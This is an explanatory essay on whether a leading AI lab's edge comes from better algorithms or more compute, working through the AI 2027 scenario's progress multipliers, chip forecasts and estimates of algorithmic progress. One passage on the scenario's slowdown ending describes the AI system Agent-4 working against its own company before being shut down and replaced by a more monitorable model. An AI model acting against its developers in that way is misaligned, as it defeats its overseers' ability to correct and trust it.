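# Algorithmic speedups and compute advantages as sources of a leading AI lab's edge

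## What does it mean to lead in algorithms or in compute?

The labs that build the most capable AI models improve them by using more computing power, or compute, and by finding better algorithms, which produce a more capable model from the same amount of compute. A lab can lead its rivals in either. Chips require money and electricity and take years to bring into production, whereas a good algorithm can reach rivals through a paper or a departing employee. Labs have also begun to use their own AI systems to search for better algorithms, so the lab with the best models might improve its algorithms fastest and extend its lead. Forecasters disagree about how large that effect will be and whether a rival with more chips could make up for it.

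In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. It describes, in dated episodes, how AI might overtake human experts within a few years. The leading lab is a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese lab, DeepCent, follows it.

### Compute and its uses

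Engineers count compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. By AI 2027's figures, OpenAI needed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, the model it released in 2023. Analysts measure a lab's capacity to do this work by counting chips. Because chips differ in speed, they convert the counts into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, converts chips by their processing performance, a rating that combines speed with the precision of the arithmetic. On the speeds it lists, Nvidia's later B200 counts as two and a half H100s.

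A number of chips can be converted into a number of operations if you know how long the chips run. If 100,000 H100s ran at full speed for four months, they would perform about 10^27 operations. Dean estimates that such a run would yield about 3 × 10^26, roughly 30% of that, because chips never reach their rated speed in practice. For comparison, the research institute Epoch AI used OpenAI's disclosed data-centre power to estimate that the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and thought that Anthropic probably had more than 1 million at the end of 2025.

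These counts are rougher than they look. Chips with equal speed ratings can differ in memory, bandwidth and software stability, so Epoch AI cautions that an H100-equivalent from one manufacturer may do more useful work than one from another. Ownership is also a poor guide to how much compute a lab uses. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, while Google rents out or uses elsewhere much of the compute that its AI lab, Google DeepMind, might seem to have.

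A lab uses its chips in three ways. Training compute goes to training the final version of a model. Experiment compute goes to testing research ideas, for instance by training many small models to see whether a new technique helps. Inference compute goes to running finished models, whether they are answering customers or doing programming or research inside the lab.

The final training run gets most of the attention but uses a small share of a lab's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and other research. OpenAI spent a further $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. So "more compute" can mean several things. A lab might own more chips than its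 rival and still train a smaller model, because its chips are busy serving customers. A follower that learns from the leader which ideas worked can skip many of the experiments and, as Epoch AI points out, could then reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

### Software efficiency and effective compute

Better methods are harder to measure than extra chips. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) explains the usual approach from the basics. It starts with a graph that has training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. With a fixed set of methods, more compute gives a more capable model, so the line rises. If a lab finds a better way to filter its training data, it can reach any given capability with less compute, and the whole line moves left. The size of that move is the gain in efficiency. If the lab needs half as much compute,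 its methods are twice as efficient.

Software efficiency (S) is the running product of such gains. It measures how much capability a lab gets from a unit of compute, relative to a reference set of methods for which S = 1. Growth in S is called algorithmic progress. Ho says this name is a little misleading, because much of the gain may come from better data. As people use it, the term covers data and changes of paradigm as well as algorithms. AI 2027, for example, counts the switch from game-playing systems to large language models as algorithmic progress.

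Multiplying software efficiency by training compute, C, gives effective compute:

E = S × C

For a pilot survey of forecasters in August 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, expressed the progress from one model to a stronger one as a multiple of compute. The multiple is how much more compute a lab would have needed to match the stronger model using algorithms from the earlier model's time, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms could have matched the old one's performance with half the compute, effective compute has grown fourfold.

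METR's definition compares an earlier model with a later one, but it can also be used to compare two labs at the same moment. The measure is then the multiple of the follower's present compute that it would need, using its own methods, to match the leader's model.

Both versions depend on deciding when two models perform equally well, which METR calls a key challenge. Researchers used to compare models by how well they predict text, but that measure misses improvements made after the first phase of training, such as training a model to reason at length before answering. METR instead relied on an imagined panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. An effective-compute figure is therefore an estimate that depends on judgment, unlike a count of chips.

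Another difficulty is that the formula treats S as independent of C, which amounts to assuming that the old and new lines on the graph are parallel. Some innovations make the line steeper instead. Ho cites experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. When a method behaves like this, a lab with more compute benefits more from it than a lab with less, even if both know exactly the same technique. Whether to credit the extra capability to algorithms or to chips is then partly a matter of convention.

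### The progress multiplier

AI 2027 uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier" to express how much AI systems speed up algorithmic progress. In its scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, which means the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in one and a half weeks without it. The multiplier accounts for everything that takes time in research, including waiting for experiments to finish as well as writing code, so coding could become many times faster while the multiplier rose only a little.

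The multiplier leaves out growth in compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, another supplement to the scenario, compare a lab that uses AI in its algorithmic research with the same lab barred from doing so. Neither version may increase its compute significantly, and they suggest a limit of about 1%. So a multiplier of 1.5 does not mean that AI progress as a whole is 1.5 times as fast. For example, if a lab's compute grows fourfold a year and its software efficiency threefold, its effective compute grows twelvefold. With a multiplier of 1.5, the lab makes eighteen months' worth of software gains in a year, a factor of 5.2, while its compute still grows fourfold. Its effective compute then grows about 21-fold, and overall progress, measured in doublings per year, is about 22% faster.

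That calculation assumes that ideas do not get harder to find. The multiplier is a relative speed, which AI 2027 illustrates with an extreme case. If the cost of training a GPT-4-class model had been halving every year and the multiplier suddenly rose to 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the research hit its limits. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to its earlier forecasts, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its timelines model for AI 2027 had implicitly assumed that a permanent doubling of research speed would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. The new model corrects this and renames the multiplier "AI software R&D uplift".

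Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate every company's multiplier against the same baseline, OpenBrain's projected human staff and compute. They chose a shared baseline because otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by dismissing researchers, or by acquiring chips that AI researchers use better than humans do. The multiplier therefore measures how useful a company's AI systems are for research, not how fast its research goes. If experiments need compute, a follower with a multiplier of 2 and a tenth of OpenBrain's chips would improve its methods more slowly than OpenBrain would with the same multiplier.

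### Share of growth and share of lead

People who ask how much algorithms matter may be asking about a lab's growth or about its lead. The first question is how much of the past year's improvement in the lab's models came from better methods and how much from more compute. The second is how much of the gap between the lab and its rival comes from each. The answers can be completely different.

At the illustrative rates above, growth splits fairly evenly between software and compute. Because the two factors multiply, their shares have to be compared on a log scale, where the threefold gain in software accounts for 44% of the twelvefold growth and the fourfold gain in compute for 56%. AI 2027's estimate that improved algorithms account for "about half" of current AI progress is likewise a share of growth.

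The lead is a ratio between labs:

leader's E ÷ follower's E = (leader's S ÷ follower's S) × (leader's C ÷ follower's C)

Suppose the leader has twice the follower's compute and both labs have equally good methods, which improve threefold a year in each. Algorithms then supply 44% of each lab's growth but none of the lead, which comes entirely from chips. The lead stays at a factor of two, however good the year's research, as long as both labs benefit equally. Ho applies the same reasoning to labs with few chips in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), writing that "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap" if both sides gain equally from a trick. Conversely, two labs with identical and fast-growing stocks of chips may owe most of their growth to compute while the whole gap between them comes from methods.

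Real leads will usually involve differences in both algorithms and compute. A leader with twice the compute and methods 1.5 times as efficient is ahead by a factor of three, and on the logarithmic measure compute accounts for 63% of that lead. These percentage shares stop making sense when the follower has more compute. If the leader's methods are three times as efficient and the follower has 1.5 times the chips, the leader is still ahead by a factor of two, and the follower would need three times the leader's compute to match it.

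Estimates of how fast algorithms improve cannot settle how much of a lead comes from algorithms. Ho concedes that one of his earlier papers on the rate of software progress implicitly assumed that all labs had the same software quality at any given time, which he calls clearly false. An estimate built on that assumption may still be of some use for measuring growth, but it cannot help explain a lead because it assumes there is no algorithmic difference between labs.

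The same logic applies to research done by AI. If AI makes the leading lab's research 1.5 times as fast, its lead widens only to the extent that AI speeds up its rivals' research by less. If the leader's software improves 5.2-fold in a year and the follower's improves threefold, the leader gains a factor of 1.7 on the follower. If the follower's AI systems are equally helpful and its research is otherwise as fast, the leader gains nothing, though both labs advance faster than before.

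### From a factor to months

A gap in effective compute is hard to picture, and most discussions of AI competition speak of months instead. The conversion asks how long a lab takes to grow by the size of the gap. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a gap of G corresponds to

months = 12 × ln G ÷ ln g

At twelvefold growth a year, a twofold gap is a lead of about 3.3 months and a threefold gap is a lead of about 5.3 months. Multiplying the factors adds the months, so a lab with both advantages, a sixfold gap, leads by about 8.6 months. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses the same conversion, counting 6 to 16 successive tenfold gains as 6 to 16 years of progress because effective compute has recently risen about tenfold a year.

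| Gap in effective compute | Months at 12x growth a year | Months at 21x growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 2x | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 3x | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 5x | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| 10x | 11.1 | 9.1 |

The right-hand column uses the growth rate of the lab with a multiplier of 1.5. A given gap equals fewer months when progress is faster, so a leader whose research accelerates can be further ahead in capability without being further ahead in months.

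The formula also converts a lead in months into a factor. AI 2027 imagines OpenBrain's competitors 3 to 9 months behind it, which at twelvefold growth is a gap of 1.9x to 6.4x. Real lags are easier to observe than the factors behind them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of capabilities. Measuring this lag doesn't require estimating S or C, so it can't show whether the developers who are behind lack chips or ideas.

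A lead in months also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the commentator scaling01, distinguishes a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from a forward-looking gap, the time until the follower gets to where the leader is now. Published figures are usually backward-looking, because looking forward requires a forecast of the follower's growth. The two agree only if the follower grows as fast as the leader did. Suppose the leader that gained a factor of 1.7 from a year with a multiplier of 1.5 started level with a rival that had the same chips and no help from AI. At the end of that year, the rival is 2.2 months behind by the backward-looking measure, but at its own slower pace it needs 2.7 months to reach the leader's present position.

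## How does AI 2027 divide the leader's gains between algorithms and compute?

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AI systems speed up its search for better algorithms, while its stock of chips grows about as fast as it would without them. The forecasters separated the two because, as Kokotajlo and Lifland point out, a lab can train with a new algorithm almost immediately, whereas a new chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. Dean expects AI systems to help only a little with chip design in 2027. He estimates that the average chip made that year will have 2.4 times the H100's performance for its size, and that the figure would be 2.2 without AI's help.

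In AI 2027, algorithms are the main source of OpenBrain's growth, accounting for roughly nine-tenths of it by mid-2027. OpenBrain's lead is harder to attribute to algorithms, because it also has more chips than any rival, and AI 2027 attributes its Chinese competitor's slower pace mainly to a shortage of chips.

### How fast the software improves

OpenBrain's progress multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. By January 2027 the latest version of its model Agent-1 can double the pace of algorithmic progress, and the new Agent-2 can triple it. Agent-3 raises the multiplier to 4 in March. It reaches 10 in June, 25 in August and, with Agent-4, 50 in September. Dean uses a simpler series of 4, 10, 50 and 2,000 for the four quarters of 2027. These look more like end-of-quarter values than the averages he labels them as, since the scenario reaches 10 only in June and 50 only in September. The 2,000 is the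 multiplier for artificial superintelligence, a system vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task, which OpenBrain doesn't have until December.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multipliers by imagining a series of milestones in AI's ability to do AI research. The first is a superhuman coder, which does the programming for AI research as well as the best human engineers, but faster and in many copies. They suppose it would write code about 100 times as fast but speed up research as a whole much less.

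AI 2027 then lists ways a lab could use easily produced code to speed up research, with a guess at the gain from each. The lab could concentrate its chips on the most urgent project (a factor of 1.5 to 3), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs before they waste compute (1.2 to 2) and test more variables at once (1.1 to 1.5). After a small deduction because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, the product is 5.8. The final estimate is a multiplier of 5, although the scenario uses 4. Nearly all of these methods let a lab learn more from a fixed number of chips.

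The later multipliers have weaker support. When AI 2027 extends the same itemised method to a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best humans at every part of the work, it gets a multiplier of 417. It treats this as too high and uses 25 instead, because two survey-based methods gave 26 and 24. One of the surveys had five respondents, all current or former staff of leading AI companies, whose guesses about the overall speedup from a huge AI workforce ranged from about 1.5x to 20x.

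For a superintelligent AI researcher, AI 2027 multiplies 25 by ten. The factor of ten comes from a survey of eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose answers implied that the best researchers' choice of experiments is worth about 3.25 times the median researcher's. AI 2027 assumes that the new system would be two such jumps above the best human. It then multiplies by eight, which it calls a rough estimate, to reach the multiplier of 2,000. The multipliers for late 2027 therefore rest on a few people's opinions about research conditions that none of them had seen.

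Kokotajlo and Lifland made the whole takeoff forecast "assuming no increases in training compute", and they list increases in training and experiment compute among the things they lacked time to model. They estimated how long human researchers with a fixed stock of chips would need to get from each milestone to the next, with medians of 4, 19 and 95 years.

The medians add up to roughly 118 years of human-paced software research, though adding medians is only a rough guide. AI 2027 fits this work between March and December 2027. The estimates are very uncertain, with an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years for the middle step alone.

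### How fast the hardware grows

Dean forecast compute separately, starting from the supply chain. He expects the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Better chips contribute 1.35x a year and larger production 1.65x. He thinks production will depend mostly on how fast suppliers can expand high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors. He also expects the leading lab's share of the stock to grow by about 1.5x a year, so its compute grows 3.4x a year.

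Only the growing share affects the lab's lead in compute, and it grows because the lab has the money to buy or rent more of the new chips. Dean projects that the lab's annual revenue will rise from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027, and its spending on compute from $6 billion to $100 billion. The lab spends the money customers pay for the best models on chips, so some of its compute advantage is a delayed result of its better models.

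The early part of this forecast has held up well. Dean estimated that OpenAI was using 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Growth of 3.4x a year would have brought that to about 1.6 million by the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.7 million. Dean calls his forecasts of chip production and ownership informed, but describes his breakdown of how a lab will use its chips as a best guess.

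That breakdown determines the size of OpenBrain's training runs. Agent-0 takes 10^27 FLOP, Agent-1 takes 4 × 10^27 and Agent-2 takes 2 × 10^28. For Agent-2, Dean gives the lab 14% of a world stock of 38 million H100-equivalents and assigns 36% of that to training, or about 1.9 million running for roughly a year. Agent-3 then adds only 10^28 FLOP to the total, and Agent-4 adds another 10^28. Cumulative training compute therefore doubles between March and December 2027, after growing fivefold from Agent-1 to Agent-2.

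Software is improving so quickly that compute has become the bottleneck, and OpenBrain chooses to keep training its existing model by reinforcement learning rather than start another giant training run. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and the lab reinforces successful attempts.

### The half-and-half rule

AI 2027 assumes that algorithms and compute each supply half of normal progress. From the multiplier of 4 in March 2027, it concludes that overall progress runs "roughly 2x" as fast. The multiplier of 10 in June gives about 5x.

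These are rounded figures. If normal progress has a speed of 1, half of it from each source, then a multiplier of m speeds up only the software half:

overall speed = (m + 1) ÷ 2

This gives 2.5 for a multiplier of 4 and 5.5 for a multiplier of 10. Halving the multiplier, as AI 2027 does, leaves out the contribution of compute. The error is small when the multiplier is large, but at 1.5, halving would imply that AI slows progress to three-quarters of its normal speed.

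The AI Futures Project's timelines model, which forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, uses the plain average in its simulation code. The code gradually raises the algorithmic rate from its present value to the superhuman coder's multiplier and averages it with the compute rate, so compute counts for half of normal progress. The compute rate can fall after a certain date, but AI never raises it. The takeoff forecast, which covers the period after the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, has no compute term, though the scenario's text still applies the half-and-half rule in June.

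If one unit is half of normal progress, algorithms contribute m units and compute contributes 1, so algorithms supply m ÷ (m + 1) of total progress. Human researchers would have made one of the m units without AI, so AI's help accounts for (m − 1) ÷ (m + 1) of total progress.

| Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Overall speed | Share from algorithms | Share from AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
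| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25x | 60% | 20% |
| January 2027 | 3 | 2x | 75% | 50% |
| March 2027 | 4 | 2.5x | 80% | 60% |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5.5x | 91% | 82% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 13x | 96% | 92% |
| September 2027 | 50 | 25.5x | 98% | 96% |

The two share columns differ most when the multiplier is low. In early 2026, algorithms supply 60% of OpenBrain's progress, but OpenBrain would have made most of that algorithmic progress without help from AI. That help accounts for more than half of total progress only once the multiplier passes 3.

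The assumption that algorithms supply half of normal progress also matters more at low multipliers. If they supplied a third instead, their share at a multiplier of 1.5 would be 43%, not 60%. At a multiplier of 10, it would still be 83%.

### Adding up the first half of 2027

The percentages can be used to estimate how much OpenBrain's effective compute grows. Suppose the multiplier is 4 in the first quarter of 2027 and 10 in the second, as in Dean's table. Three months at 4 and three months at 10 equal 3.5 years of progress at the human pace. If software efficiency triples every year at that pace, the software gain is 3^3.5, or about 47x. Over the same period, the lab's total compute rises from an average of 7 million H100-equivalents to 9 million, a factor of 1.3. On a log scale, algorithms account for 94% of the combined gain.

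That estimate is generous. If the multiplier climbs smoothly from 3 at the start of January to 4 at the end of March and 10 at the end of June, the six months contain only 2.5 years of human-paced progress. The compute figure is low, because it compares quarterly averages that are only three months apart. At 3.4x a year, compute would grow 1.8x in six months.

| | Multipliers of 4, then 10 | Multiplier rising from 3 to 10 |
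|---|---|---|
| Human-paced progress in six months | 3.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Gain in software efficiency | 47x | 16x |
| Growth in compute | 1.3x | 1.8x |
| Combined gain | about 60x | about 29x |
| Algorithms' share of the gain | 94% | 82% |

Algorithms contribute more than compute either way, but the size of the software gain is very uncertain. Neither column allows for diminishing returns, and a 47x gain means halving the compute needed for a given capability about five and a half times, which is already within the range where progress stalls in the scenario's own example. The gain also depends heavily on the threefold annual rate. If software efficiency only doubled each year at the human pace, 3.5 years of progress would give 11x instead of 47x.

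### How hardware feeds the software gains

In the scenario, OpenBrain uses most of its new compute for research, but the calculations above treat the software gain as independent of compute. The table below shows Dean's forecast of the leading lab's total compute multiplied by the shares he assigns to training runs and to experiments.

| Period | Total compute (H100-equivalents) | Training runs | Experiments |
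|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 250,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 2026 | 4 million | 1.6 million | 240,000 |
| Q1 2027 | 7 million | 2.1 million | 980,000 |
| Q2 2027 | 9 million | 2.4 million | 1.9 million |
| Q3 2027 | 12 million | 2.6 million | 3.4 million |
| Q4 2027 | 15 million | 3.0 million | 5.3 million |

Between the first and last quarters of 2027, compute for training runs grows 1.4-fold and compute for experiments grows 5.4-fold. Experiment compute grows this much because the lab's total compute slightly more than doubles and the share used for experiments rises from 14% to 35%. Dean raises that share because he expects experiments to become the bottleneck once AI does most of the labour.

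He keeps the share of compute for running AI researchers at 6%, again because there is plenty of labour by then and a bigger share would take chips away from experiments. AI 2027 gives the same explanation in September 2027, when 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as humans. They make algorithmic progress only about 50 times as fast, because OpenBrain lacks the compute to run more experiments.

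The AI workforce also depends on chips. Dean projects that the lab will run 300,000 copies on about 400,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027, and 600,000 faster copies on about 1 million in the fourth. A rival that obtained the same model but had a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many copies at the same speed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland defined the multiplier with compute held fixed, but compute grows in the scenario. The effect of that growth depends on how strongly research speed responds to experiment compute. From informal surveys, they estimate that research with a tenth of the compute would run at 40% of its speed. By that rule, 5.4x more experiment compute would make research about twice as fast.

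It is unclear whether the scenario's multipliers include this doubling. If they don't, OpenBrain's research is faster than the multipliers indicate. If they do, some of the progress that the half-and-half rule credits to algorithms comes from chips.

### Who has the compute

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has both the best algorithms and the most chips. In February 2027 it has twice DeepCent's compute, and other US companies together have "5x as much as them". "Them" could mean OpenBrain or DeepCent, but the shares of world compute in August 2027 suggest it means DeepCent. OpenBrain has 20%, China 10% and all US companies together 70%, which leaves 50% for the other US companies. That is five times China's share but only two and a half times OpenBrain's.

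Dean breaks the total down by developer. His illustrative figures for the end of 2027 assume that OpenAI is the leading lab. They cover compute used to develop general AI systems, so they exclude chips such as those that run Google's and Meta's recommendation algorithms.

| Developer | Share of world AI compute, end of 2024 | Share, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Google | 6% | 16% |
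| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| China | 2–3% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Meta | 4% | 6% |

At the end of 2027, the leader has the most compute, and Google is the closest rival with 80% as much. In 2024, however, Google used slightly more compute than OpenAI to develop general AI, even though Dean estimates that this work took only about 30% of Google's chips. Google owned 21% of the world's AI compute, so it could in principle have used four times as much for this work as OpenAI did.

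Dean forecasts that by the end of 2027 Google will use 90% of its chips for general AI, but its share of the world's stock will have fallen to 18%, so even all of its chips would not match OpenAI's 20%. Google could plausibly be a follower with more compute than the leader at the start of the forecast, but not by the end, so the scenario cannot show whether extra chips would make up for worse algorithms.

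In the scenario, the other US companies together have more compute than OpenBrain, but they work separately, and no two of them combine their chips to catch up. In July 2027 they release systems that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, which puts them about six months behind.

AI 2027 explains only one rival's position in detail, that of DeepCent. By August 2027, DeepCent is running a model it stole from OpenBrain and has trained further, yet it moves at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's compute, so AI 2027 seems to assume that halving compute roughly halves speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey rule suggests that halving compute would leave research at about 76% of its speed.

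AI 2027's definition of the multiplier makes it harder to accept its claim that most of this lead comes from chips. In the same month, DeepCent's AI systems give it a multiplier of 10, against OpenBrain's 25. Since both multipliers share OpenBrain's baseline, the difference between them should come only from the quality of the AI systems. That difference alone would hold DeepCent's algorithmic progress to 40% of OpenBrain's pace, before any penalty for having fewer chips. Either DeepCent should be moving at least that slowly, or the multipliers also reflect compute. The scenario's numbers therefore don't cleanly divide the lead between algorithms and compute.

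DeepCent's chips are also of lower average quality and several kinds, and it needs more of them for the same processing power. This makes them harder to connect and program. In AI 2027, the stolen Agent-2 does much of the engineering needed to fix this, and within about a month DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the US companies use theirs. The better software largely makes up for the chips' lower quality, but not for DeepCent's shortage of chips.

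### Pooling the rivals' chips

Compute plays a larger part in the slowdown ending, one of two endings in AI 2027. In that ending, OpenBrain finds that Agent-4 is working against the company and shuts the model down. The replacement, Safer-1, is easier to monitor but less capable, speeding up AI research 20x compared with Agent-4's 70x. By December 2027 OpenBrain has lost its lead, and its AI systems are about as capable as DeepCent's.

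The US government responds by getting OpenBrain more compute. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of the five US companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to it. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. Another 20% remains in the US but is too scattered, or too needed for critical work, to bring together. The companies' leaders agree to the plan in return for places in the merged project.

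OpenBrain then "slowly" regains the lead because it has more chips. In February 2028 its new system, Safer-3, has a multiplier of 200, and DeepCent's has 150. AI 2027 acknowledges that brilliant researchers once made up for a lack of compute, as with the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model. It says this advantage has disappeared by this point because AI systems do all the research in both countries.

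This is the closest the scenario comes to testing chips against algorithms. After about three months with five times DeepCent's compute, OpenBrain's multiplier is only a third higher. Even that gain isn't due to compute alone, because US cyberattacks slow DeepCent by 25% in December and 40% in February, and OpenBrain has absorbed staff from the other companies. OpenBrain also starts level with DeepCent, so the episode doesn't show how a lab with more chips would fare if it started behind. The outcome reflects what the writers believe about compute and is not evidence that they are right.

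### What the forecasters have revised

The forecasters no longer expect these events on the scenario's dates. In notes added to AI 2027, they explain that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved their median date for the superhuman coder a year and a half later. The AI Futures Project replaced its model in December 2025, and the new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier one had.

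Automating coding later would change the split between algorithms and compute. Before coding is automated the multiplier is low, and at 1.5 compute still supplies 40% of progress, so more years at that level would mean more of the growth coming from chips. But Dean expects chip production to grow more slowly after 2027, at about 1.25x a year instead of 1.65x, because AI will by then use a large part of the capacity for making advanced wafers. If coding is automated around 2030, the leader's software progress would start to accelerate while its compute and its rivals' compute were growing more slowly than the scenario assumes.

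## How much of recent AI progress came from better algorithms?

AI 2027's assumption that algorithms and compute each supply half of normal progress roughly matches the main measurements. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year. The two main estimates of algorithmic progress are threefold and sixfold a year, which would make the algorithms' share of growth 41% or 53%. Both estimates are very uncertain. Later experiments also suggest that much of the measured progress came from better training data, and that some of the most valuable algorithms help only in large training runs. To the extent that this is true, nobody can separate the contributions of algorithms and compute.

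### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers can't observe software efficiency directly, so they infer it from the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They find the least training compute that reached that level in each year and measure how fast it falls. If a test score that took 10^25 FLOP one year takes 2 × 10^24 the next, software efficiency has grown fivefold. Any improvement that extra compute can't explain counts as algorithmic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate technological progress, as the growth left over after accounting for more workers and machines.

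The simplest version of the method draws a line through the few models near a given performance level, which can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, training efficiency would improve more than 200-million-fold in a year. Ho treats this comparison as an outlier and doubts that it reflects real progress.

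Statistical models avoid some of this noise by fitting one formula to many AI models at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) did this with 230 language models, 103 of them Transformers. Its data ran from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. On updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5x to 64x. Ho reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the paper could have overstated the growth rate by up to a factor of nine because it assumed equal software quality at every lab.

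These figures describe progress at the frontier. The compute needed to repeat what another lab has already done seems to fall much faster, by 16x to 60x a year, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

### Putting every model on one scale

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, become too easy within a year or two, so no single one can track progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, fitted so that the gap between the two predicts the model's score. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. The best models have gained about 0.55 a year.

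To separate compute from methods, they used the formula

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k required models that differed in size but shared the same algorithms and data. Only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough data. Each had four models, and the average k was 0.168.

Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a lab would need about six times as much compute (exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168)), which is where the sixfold estimate comes from. The rise in b leaves about 0.25 of the yearly 0.55 gain to be explained by compute. At the same k, this implies that training compute grew about 4.5x a year, close to the growth analysts find by tracking training runs.

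The estimate depends heavily on k, which is estimated from a dozen models by one developer. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4x a year. Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a gain of 20x a year, because a lower k means that compute adds less capability and more of the improvement must come from better methods. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 result less, but they had no strong reason to discard it. Estimates across the three families range from 1x to 50x. The central estimate rose to 9x when they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

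### Algorithms' share of growth

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which it last updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. If software efficiency grows by a factor s each year and training compute by a factor c, then

algorithms' share = ln s ÷ (ln s + ln c)

The table applies this to each estimate, with c = 5.

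| Estimate | Software gain a year | Algorithms' share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3x (1.5x to 64x) | 41% (20% to 72%) |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6x (1x to 50x) | 53% (0% to 71%) |
| Ho and colleagues, best methods | 9x (3x to 40x) | 58% (41% to 70%) |
| Ho's best guess in 2026 | 10x (2x to 50x) | 59% (30% to 71%) |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are statistical intervals and the last is Ho's own 80% interval. His best guess is higher than the others partly because he tried to include post-training, the later training in which a lab teaches a model to follow instructions or reason.

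The uncertainty about compute matters much less. With a threefold improvement in software, the algorithms' share would be 44% if compute grew fourfold and 38% if it grew sixfold.

Other publications from 2026 give similar figures but add little independent evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x a year, which it takes from a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5x from better hardware, 2.5x from investment and 3x from algorithms to get effective compute growth of about 11x a year, which it rounds down to 10x. Algorithms supply about 45% of that growth on a log scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months, or 6.3x a year.

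Such figures can also agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* looks at three estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, and argues that they measure different things. Two measure the compute needed to train a model, and the third measures the compute needed to run one.

### Progress from better data

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain such fast growth. If efficiency grew 10x a year, which is his own best guess, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two models' designs don't look different enough to account for that.

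Training data changed much more. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2, trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with Alibaba's later Qwen3. Qwen3's developers trained it on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions to improve its benchmark results. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. Labs also spend heavily on data. Ho notes that Surge AI, a data-labelling company, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

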